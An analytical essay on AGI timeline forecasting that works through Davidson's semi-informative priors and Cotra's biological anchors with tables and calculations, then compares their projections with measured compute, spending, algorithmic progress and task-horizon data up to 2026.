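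Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. He starts with what one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020, the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and training GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. Together, the lower price and larger budget increased the computation by 17.7 orders of magnitude, or 4,087 trials. He expects the price to fall by another two orders of magnitude by 2036 and the largest budget to reach $100 million on a conservative assumption or $100 billion on an aggressive one.

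To set m, Davidson needs to estimate how much computation is worth a given amount of research. In the study of image classifiers that Cotra used, the efficiency of methods doubled about five and a half times in seven years. If AI research grew by 11% a year, total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period. Davidson's central assumption is that one doubling of research is worth five doublings of computation, so m is five times as large as it is when he measures effort in researcher-years.

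| Trial | m | Failures by 2020 (n) | Trials from 2021 to 2036 (k) | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 300 | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 1,266 | 671 | 168 | 8.0% |
| 1% more computation, $100 million budget | 6,326 | 4,087 | 772 | 6.9% |
| 1% more computation, $100 billion budget | 6,326 | 4,087 | 1,466 | 12% |

With the faster growth in the last row, computation would increase by 6.3 orders of magnitude in 16 years, after increasing by 17.7 in the previous 64. Cotra's spending forecast is much closer to the aggressive assumption than to the conservative one.

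### Adding the biological estimates

Davidson sets the starting probability for calendar years and researcher-years without using biology. He also tries three versions for computation that are based on biological estimates, though he admits these depart from the spirit of the exercise.

One version assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run matches the 10^24 FLOP a brain performs in 30 years. It gives a 12% chance by 2036, averaged over the two budgets. Another assumes a 50% chance by the time a run matches evolution's 10^41 FLOP, and gives about 17%. The second figure is higher, which is odd because evolution's total is 10^17 times as large.

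This is because the two versions start counting failures at different points. The lifetime version starts with one dollar's worth of computation in 1956, so it counts thousands of failures. It also implies about a 50% chance that AGI would have arrived by roughly 2020, which makes those failures surprising. The evolution version starts only when a run reaches 10^21 FLOP, about what a brain performs in two weeks. Davidson reasons that developers would have to run the first AGI for at least two weeks to find its faults. GPT-3 used only about 300 times the starting amount of computation, so this version counts very few failures.

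The third version also starts at 10^21 FLOP. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly across the 20 orders of magnitude up to evolution's total and gives 22%. Davidson averages the three versions with his earlier estimate for computation to get 15%. Two of those four estimates use the late start, so disregarding most past failures raises the figure at least as much as the biology does.

### From three answers to one

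For his overall forecast, Davidson gives each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusts these weights according to the probability of nobody building AGI by 2020 under each view. With the values in the table, that probability is 82% for the calendar-year version and 65% for the researcher-year version, so the researcher-year version loses some weight. The probability is 100% if AGI is impossible, so that view gains some weight.

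The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. His low and high estimates are 1% and 18% for 2036, and 5% and 35% for 2100. The figures for 2100 assume that growth slows. In the central case, research workforce growth falls to about 4% a year after 2036, and spending on the largest training run stays at $1 billion.

Davidson admits that the model makes AGI too likely in the near term, because it ignores how far the AI systems of 2020 were from AGI. Assuming that nobody will build AGI by 2025 lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Part of this drop comes from the shorter time left rather than from anything about AI. In the calendar-year version, the same assumption lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 2.9%, almost entirely because 11 years remain instead of 16.

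### Was success possible from the start?

*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (Epoch AI, 2022) explains Davidson's model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials that all have the same chance of success. The model therefore makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI to be first built, although real research builds on earlier research and nobody could have built AGI that year.

Davidson tests how much this matters by supposing that AGI requires several independent achievements. To keep the comparison fair, he holds the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25%. The chance by 2036 then rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100, because requiring more achievements shifts probability from the early years to later ones. A model in which researchers must complete the steps in order gives similar results after about 50 years.

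These results depend on not knowing how many steps are left. Suppose instead that a forecaster knows of three independent problems that researchers have worked on since 1956 without success, and gives each one Laplace's 20% chance of being solved by 2036. The chance of solving all three is then 0.8%. So the assumption of identical trials causes little error by itself. Davidson's decision to ignore everything people know about how far the research has come matters much more. He does this deliberately, to get a starting point that can be adjusted using other evidence.

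### Does a unit of effort keep buying the same progress?

Davidson could have treated every researcher-year as one trial, instead of every 1% increase in the total. At 11% annual growth, people would put over four times as many researcher-years into AI from 2021 to 2036 as they had from 1956 to 2020. When he tried this definition with Laplace's starting probability, he got a 71% chance of AGI by 2036. The definition assumes that a researcher-year in 2036 advances the field as much as one in 1956 did.

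Research in other fields suggests otherwise. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separate growth into two factors:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers, so it also counts money spent on equipment.

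Computer chips are a clear case of falling research productivity. The density of chips kept doubling at a steady pace, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate stayed about the same, research productivity fell by the same factor, or roughly 7% a year. In farming and medicine, too, research effort generally rose substantially while productivity fell. The farming figures compare growth in yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with the research effort devoted to those crops. The medical figures cover newly approved drugs and the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

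Progress can continue while research productivity falls, as it did with chips, because the industry kept adding researchers. A forecaster who extrapolates such progress must therefore also ask whether the effort can keep growing. Davidson expects the number of AI researchers to level off eventually, since at 11% growth they would soon make up most of the human population. With a constant workforce, each 1% increase in cumulative research effort takes longer than the last, so the number of trials per year falls.

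Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on the paper, questions the benchmark that Bloom and colleagues use. They call ideas harder to find when a constant number of researchers produces a falling percentage growth rate. Measured by absolute gains instead, chip research became far more productive. If density doubles every two years, it grows about a millionfold in 40 years, and so does the amount that each doubling adds. Even with 18 times as many researchers, each one then adds over 50,000 times as much density as a researcher did at the start.

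Davidson's forecast depends on the same choice. In his economic model, each 1% increase in total research raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage, and the findings on research productivity support this part of the forecast. For chips, research effort doubled about four times while density doubled about 20 times, which is about five doublings of density per doubling of effort. This is close to his figure of five and a half for image classifiers, although that figure comes from one benchmark over seven years and an assumed growth rate for research.

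He also assumes that each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same chance of producing AGI. He could have given the same chance to each absolute improvement, which would make later progress much more likely to succeed. He prefers percentages because his uncertainty about the required effort spans several orders of magnitude, and because major breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each 1% of progress. These are reasonable grounds for a starting point, but the assumption is a judgment about AGI that the data on chips and crops neither support nor contradict.

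### When AI systems do part of the research

So far a researcher-year has meant a year of work by a person. Once AI systems do some of the research, counting only people understates the effort. Suppose AI does a share s of the work, people spend all their time on the rest, and research needs both parts in fixed proportions. Each person's output is then multiplied by 1 / (1 − s).

The next table applies this to Davidson's researcher-year trials over ten years, starting from the 671 failures he counts up to 2020. The shares are invented, and each stays constant for the ten years.

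| Share of research done by AI | Output per researcher | Trials in ten years | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 105 | 5.1% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 125 | 6.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 155 | 7.4% |
| 90% | 10 | 298 | 13% |

Even a tenfold increase in output doesn't triple the chance, because each trial is a percentage of all the research done so far. The effect would be greater if the share kept rising, since growth would then speed up. It would be smaller if researchers had to wait for experiments, because AI assistants can't speed up a training run without more chips.

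None of Davidson's three kinds of trial captures this change well. Calendar years don't reflect it, and researcher-years count only people. His measure of computation covers the largest training run, so it leaves out the computation that developers use to run AI systems as researchers. His 2023 model addresses this by adding AI-driven research to estimates like Cotra's.

The share of research that AI does is also hard to estimate, because the amount of code it writes is a poor guide. If programming takes 30% of a researcher's time and AI does 80% of the programming, the share is 24% and output rises by about a third, or by less if people have to check the code. Choosing which experiments to run may take few hours, but if only people can do it well, it can still limit the pace of the whole project.

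As AI does a larger share of AI research, the meaning of a year without AGI also changes. For most of the field's history, such a year showed only that people had failed again. If AI systems came to do half of AI research in a year that still ended without AGI, the formula would count that year as more failed trials and lower the chance of success for each later trial. Most people would raise it instead, because a system that can do AI research already has many of the abilities that AGI requires. Davidson himself considers his framework less useful when forecasters can measure progress toward the goal or expect clear signs before it is reached. The share of research that AI does may be such a sign, and the person he imagines in isolation since 1956 would not know about it.

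## How the 2020 forecast compares with events up to 2026

By 2025 researchers had measured the three rates in Cotra's forecast: how fast computation gets cheaper, how fast spending on the largest training run grows, and how fast methods improve. Cotra was almost exactly right about prices and close on spending, but methods improved much faster than she expected. Correcting that rate alone moves the date for her medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight in her forecast, from about 2045 to about 2032.

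Her estimate of how much computation is needed is harder to check, because measured growth shows when developers can afford a given amount but not whether that amount is enough.

### Spending, prices and the length of training runs

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy 1.32 times as much each year. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* gives a measured rate of 1.35, with a range of 1.25 to 1.47.

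Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, released that February (cited in John Crox's comment on his *Takeoff speeds update*, 2025). Her forecast was too high by a factor of two or three, a small error given that she predicted a 200-fold rise from the $4.6 million GPT-3 had cost. However, it covers only the largest run. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, so a run like GPT-4.5 used only around 5% of a year's budget. The rest went to experiments, smaller models and serving customers.

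Cotra's price and spending trends together implied that a developer could afford 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's projection of physical computation was therefore right to within about a factor of four, over five years in which the largest training run grew several hundredfold.

Cotra expected affordable computation to grow by a factor of only 1.9 a year from 2025 onwards. Crox reports that it has recently grown by a factor of four to five a year, and he doesn't expect this to last beyond about 2030. By then, each leading developer would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training and about as much again to serve customers. The slowdown Cotra assumed may still come, but later and from a higher level of computation.

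Neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for longer training runs. A run that lasts twice as long gets twice the computation from the same chips, and Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. This can't continue for long, because a longer run has to start earlier, with worse chips and worse methods. If chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and methods by a factor of 3, together they improve by a factor of 4.05. A run of L years that has to finish on a given date then produces effective compute in proportion to

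L / 4.05^L

This is greatest when L is 1 / ln(4.05), or 0.71 years (8.6 months), which is also Epoch AI's central estimate of the limit. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach that length in about May 2027, though the date could plausibly be from August 2025 to September 2029.

### Why one study of image classifiers misled

Cotra expected better methods to halve the computation required every two to three years, a gain of 1.3 to 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI's central estimate is 3 times a year, with a range of 2 to 6. Over five years, the requirement would fall roughly fourfold at Cotra's rate and about 240-fold at Epoch AI's central estimate.

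Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier from 2012. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that this was an easy target. Researchers had already found most of the big reductions in computation at that level of performance, but many remained to be found for the most capable models. Later research showed that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

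Some improvements also appear only in large models. One example, which Crox credits to David Schneider-Joseph, is the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. It beats older designs at the size of today's models but does worse in small ones. A study that measures how little computing power researchers need to match a small model from 2012 would miss that gain. The chess comparison showed the same pattern, since software mattered far more at the higher standard of play.

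The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), most of which predates the boom in deep learning. Christiano thought its results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months, and even 13 months means an improvement of only 1.9 times a year. So the fastest figure she had was still too slow. She then made the error worse by lengthening the 16-month halving time in Hernandez and Brown's study to two or three years.

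More recent estimates disagree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that are roughly consistent: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, a guess of about four times a year by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of about three times a year by Gundlach and colleagues. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, puts the gain between 2023 and 2025 at 16 to 60 times a year. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. Unlike Epoch AI's estimate, it includes improvements made after a model's initial training.

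If methods improved 60-fold a year while physical computation grew 4.5-fold a year, developers would gain twelve orders of magnitude in five years. By Cotra's reckoning, transformative AI would then have been due in about 2025. The most likely explanation is that the 60-fold estimate measures something other than progress in the best methods. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the analysis points out that it depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-3, two models whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could match such models with far less computation, but this doesn't mean that the best methods improved by the same factor.

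Even the lower estimates have weaknesses. Crox notes that Epoch AI had few data points, combined different tests, and couldn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data. Algorithmic progress may also depend on growth in computation. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review of past advances, which found that researchers needed large amounts of computation to develop and confirm the most important ones. If so, forecasters can't assume methods will keep improving at the same pace once spending levels off.

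### What faster growth does to the date

Crox puts the measured growth of effective compute at about 12 times a year, compared with 2.5 times in Davidson's model. Cotra's rates after 2025 also multiply to about 2.5 (1.41 for spending, 1.32 for prices and 1.32 for methods). Alexander's review gives 3.6 for expected growth and 10.7 for measured growth, but it also uses 3.6 for the measured growth of physical computation alone. The table shows how long growth at each rate would take to cover twelve orders of magnitude, Alexander's rough figure for the distance from GPT-3 to AGI.

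| Growth in effective compute | Factor per year | Time for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, from Crox | 2.5 | 30 years |
| Expected, from Alexander | 3.6 | 22 years |
| Measured, from Alexander | 10.7 | 12 years |
| Measured, from Crox | 12 | 11 years |

Counting from 2020, the expected rates give 2050 or 2042 and the measured ones give 2032 or 2031.

Alexander blames most of the error on algorithmic progress. For Cotra's forecast, this holds up. Her medium-horizon requirement became affordable in about 2045. With Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time and everything else unchanged, the date would have been about 2039, and with Epoch AI's factor of 3 it would have been about 2032. So her choice to adjust the study's figure cost about six years, and the study itself cost another seven. (These dates ignore the limits she placed on how far better methods could reduce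 a requirement. At a factor of 3 a year, progress would probably break through such limits within a decade.)

By Crox's figures, the error in Davidson's model was split more evenly between physical computation and software. In the model's original settings, world spending on chips grew by 19% a year relative to the economy, the share of chips used for training grew by 55%, and the economy grew by 3%. Together these multiply physical computation by 1.9 a year, before a small addition for better hardware, while the measured factor was four to five. For software, the settings imply a factor of about 1.25 a year, while the measured factor was 3. Both measured factors were a little over twice what the settings implied.

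*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's 2023 report, added the work that AI systems do before they reach AGI, which Cotra had left out. In his model, effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can perform. As that share rises, AI systems take over part of the research on chips and software, which makes effective compute grow faster. Investment also rises sharply once AI can perform about 6% of the work in the economy and 20% of the work in AI research. According to Alexander, these changes moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

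Crox changed the model's growth rates and its requirement. His starting version gave 2040 as the date for AI that can do all the tasks in the economy.

| Version of Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox also worked out separate scenarios, with dates from 2026 to about 2035 and a mean of 2030. Alexander attributes the 2030 figure to putting Epoch AI's numbers into the model, but the new growth rates alone brought the date forward only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from lowering the compute requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32.

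Crox based the lower requirement on the abilities of existing AI rather than on biology. He estimated that the leading systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute (in terms of 2022 methods) and could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had put the gap between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do all of them at six orders of magnitude, so the 2024 systems were a little over five orders short. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence and considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. In his conservative scenario, he uses 1% and widens Davidson's gap to eight orders, which raises the requirement to 10^35 FLOP. Forecasters who accept all the measured growth rates can therefore differ from Crox by several years, depending on how useful they think the AI of 2024 was.

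### Training runs beside the anchors

A human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by age 32. Training runs had passed that total by April 2022, when Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens and then by six, a common approximation that Crox also uses, gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for PaLM. GPT-4 took about 3 × 10^25 by Crox's figure, and Grok-3 took more than 10^26. If training compute has kept growing four to five times a year since then, the largest run in October 2026 is around 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the brain's total.

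A forecaster who assumed that AGI would require one brain lifetime of computation, with a conversion factor of 1, would therefore have expected AGI by 2022, but PaLM was far from it. Cotra's factor of 1,000 for this anchor was a guess, but she was right that a machine would need a large factor.

Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 methods, so a fair comparison has to adjust today's runs for improvements in methods since then. At a threefold improvement a year, one FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as about 700 did in 2020, so a run of 10^27 FLOP counts as 7 × 10^29. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range give 6 × 10^28 and 5 × 10^31. The table shows how many orders of magnitude remain to each anchor's median.

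| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Remaining if methods improved 2× a year | Remaining at 3× | Remaining at 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2.2 | 1.1 | Passed |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 9.2 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 9.3 |

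Nobody can be certain whether developers have passed the short-horizon median, because that depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers know only roughly. At the central estimate of that rate, the medium-horizon anchor is 4.6 orders of magnitude away, and developers would reach it by early 2031 if effective compute kept growing 12-fold a year. Crox expects electricity to become a serious constraint at about 10^29 FLOP of physical computation. If training runs stopped growing at that point, better methods alone would have to supply the last 2.6 orders of magnitude, and developers would reach the anchor in about 2032.

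Alexander also compares the horizon anchors with what AI systems can do, using measurements by METR, which tests AI systems on tasks and records how long each task would take a skilled person. In February 2026 he wrote that the best systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching those that take a day. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the task length at which it succeeded about half the time. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

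Cotra's horizon is the length of one training example, and a model may be able to do tasks far longer than the examples it learned from. The short-horizon anchor may therefore still be viable, although Alexander concludes that it is ruled out because systems can do short tasks and aren't yet AGI. Today's language models got most of their training from predicting the next word, where feedback comes almost immediately, and they can do work that takes a person hours. That is some evidence for the shorter horizons, although developers have also trained these models on longer tasks.

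He is more persuasive about long horizons. Few projects need one person to work for several years without a break, and most of those that do can be split up. He asks whether the average employee of an AI company stays for a year. If not, a series of people with shorter horizons can evidently do valuable work.

By September 2026, AI systems' abilities varied a good deal between fields. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch AI's index of general capability, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that it led on mathematics benchmarks and not on software engineering ones. People disagree about whether such systems already count as AGI, partly because they define it differently. The world economy is growing nowhere near the 30% a year in Cotra's definition of transformative AI, but that doesn't rule out a transformative model, because businesses would need time to put one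 to work.

### Does reasoning before answering change the comparison?

Yudkowsky expected researchers to find an approach quite different from the one Cotra's forecast scaled up. Whether they have done so depends on how one classifies a change that began in 2024. OpenAI's o1 and later models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so they use much more computation at run time. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good answers.

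Alexander sees a break in METR's trend at about this point, but he doesn't consider it the kind of new paradigm he understood Yudkowsky to be predicting. The break affected something Cotra wasn't measuring, and he thinks it was probably too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. Otherwise, performance has mostly kept rising with computation as researchers' formulas predicted.

Critics of his review reply that this is what Yudkowsky was talking about. OpenAI used about 100 times as much training compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and about 100 times as much for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, but at most about ten times as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-4. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. Someone who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed much of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

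Others accept that reasoning gave developers a year or two of progress for little extra spending, but doubt that it changes the longer trend. Run-time computation costs money every time someone uses the model, and on hard tasks it can soon cost more than hiring a person. Reinforcement learning is also far less efficient than predicting text, perhaps by a factor of 1,000 or more. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* offers some support for this view. It reports that in early 2025, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said they could keep increasing reinforcement learning at their current rate for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure.

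Reinforcement learning fits Cotra's framework fairly well. If a model writes 10,000 tokens before anyone can check its answer, one training example takes about 10,000 times as much compute as predicting one token. This is a longer horizon in her framework, and her formula already includes the extra compute that longer horizons require.

Run-time reasoning is harder to fit into the forecast. Cotra's requirement covers only training, but two models with the same training compute can now differ greatly in ability because one reasons for longer. A forecaster could convert the difference into effective compute by estimating how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. That amount probably varies by task, and is probably larger for a mathematical proof than for a question that depends on knowing a fact. The critics are therefore right that Cotra's model has a gap, but counting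 FLOP is still useful because developers continue to improve these systems largely by using more computation.

### Scoring both sides

Yudkowsky's claim that Cotra's dates were too late looks right so far. Alexander describes current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect the present approach to fail. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. But Yudkowsky gave no median, so he can get credit only for predicting the direction of her error, not its size.

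His reasons have held up less well than his conclusion. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones before then. Alexander describes this as a claim that AGI would come early, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it, and says the first possibility happened. Nobody has strictly tested his suspicion that GPT's exact design would level off not far beyond GPT-3, because developers kept improving their techniques. But GPT-4 was a very large advance on GPT-3, and its successors have gone much further without abandoning the basic approach. Karnofsky's bet on a similar design has held up better.

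It is still unclear whether the biological anchors were useful. Alexander thinks they match how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, and he points out that Cotra's model gives a date close to current expectations once two of its growth rates are corrected. However, those expectations are themselves forecasts. Effective compute is also growing about 12-fold a year, so a 100-fold error in the compute requirement would shift the date by less than two years. Even if AGI arrives around 2030, that won't show Cotra's central estimate of the requirement was right.

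A forecast can also give the right date even if the calculation behind it is wrong. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that around 2000, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg both predicted AGI for the late 2020s, using only the speed of the human brain. If AGI does arrive then, Kurzweil's date will have been right even though his forecast of how much cheap computing power would be available was at least 100 times too high.

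Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He accuses Open Philanthropy of promoting a median estimate of about 30 years at the expense of better forecasts and letting that estimate control funding. He asks for evidence that anyone there with shorter timelines had real power over grants before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A commenter with some knowledge of the organisation's thinking agrees that its position in 2020 was roughly 30 years, but doubts that this changed its technical grants much, since people usually prefer to prepare for scenarios in which AI comes soon. Someone who helped build Davidson's model adds that its basic version, which gave earlier dates, existed by December 2021.

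The first commenter calls the computation-based approach "the worst form of timelines prediction", except for all the others that people have tried. The commenter thinks Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she ignored how AI would help with AI research. Alexander disagrees, because that help had barely begun to have an effect by early 2026. He is right about the growth rates up to 2025, which were already far above her forecast, but the commenter's explanation may matter more for later years.

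Another participant asks how much an argument should change anyone's forecast if it is a little crazy but the best available. The participant says that spelling it out in detail shouldn't change a forecast much if it is unlikely to be right. The first commenter answers that someone who starts with almost no idea of the date can reasonably learn a lot from weak evidence. But the commenter concedes that there is little support for the claim that human inventions lag behind natural designs by a similar factor in many fields. The commenter would like to see the comparison repeated with the technology of 1950 or 2000, to find out whether the gap stays similar over time.

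### What forecasters use instead

According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, Davidson's model and Epoch AI's later model GATE both took their training requirement from Cotra's anchor method and added the effect of AI on research. Crox replaced the training requirement with an estimate of how much research AI could already do.

Epoch AI has also tried to estimate the requirement from AI models themselves, using a "Direct Approach" explained in the forum post *Now this is forecasting*. The approach starts from scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs that predict how closely a model's output will match human writing for a given amount of computation. If nobody can tell a model's work on some task from a person's, the model is presumably as competent as a person at that task. A forecaster can therefore estimate how much training would make the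 two indistinguishable. Human judges are slower to spot a difference than an ideal judge, so the calculation includes a "human slowdown factor" that lowers the requirement. Changing that factor, or the standard for being indistinguishable, moves the median date considerably.

Other forecasts start from METR's task lengths. The AI Futures team guessed that AI would start to improve itself in earnest once it could handle projects that take people between a few weeks and a few months. The calculation is the same as before, but uses hours of human work instead of FLOP. A working month is about 170 hours, roughly ten times the longest task length METR could measure, 16 hours, so the length would have to double about 3.4 times to reach a month. At an assumed rate of one doubling every four months, that would take a little over a year.

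The AI Futures Project's forecasts are specific enough to check early. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, its members described AI taking over all coding work and reaching superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* finds that events were moving at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. If they continued at 65%, the same events would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, and the group expects slower growth in computing and staff to delay them further.

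People can measure task length on existing systems, which nobody could do with evolution's total computation. But task length still needs a conversion factor, because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs and its measure requires success only half the time. Alexander warns that a real-life project of a few weeks might correspond to a totally different number on METR's graph.
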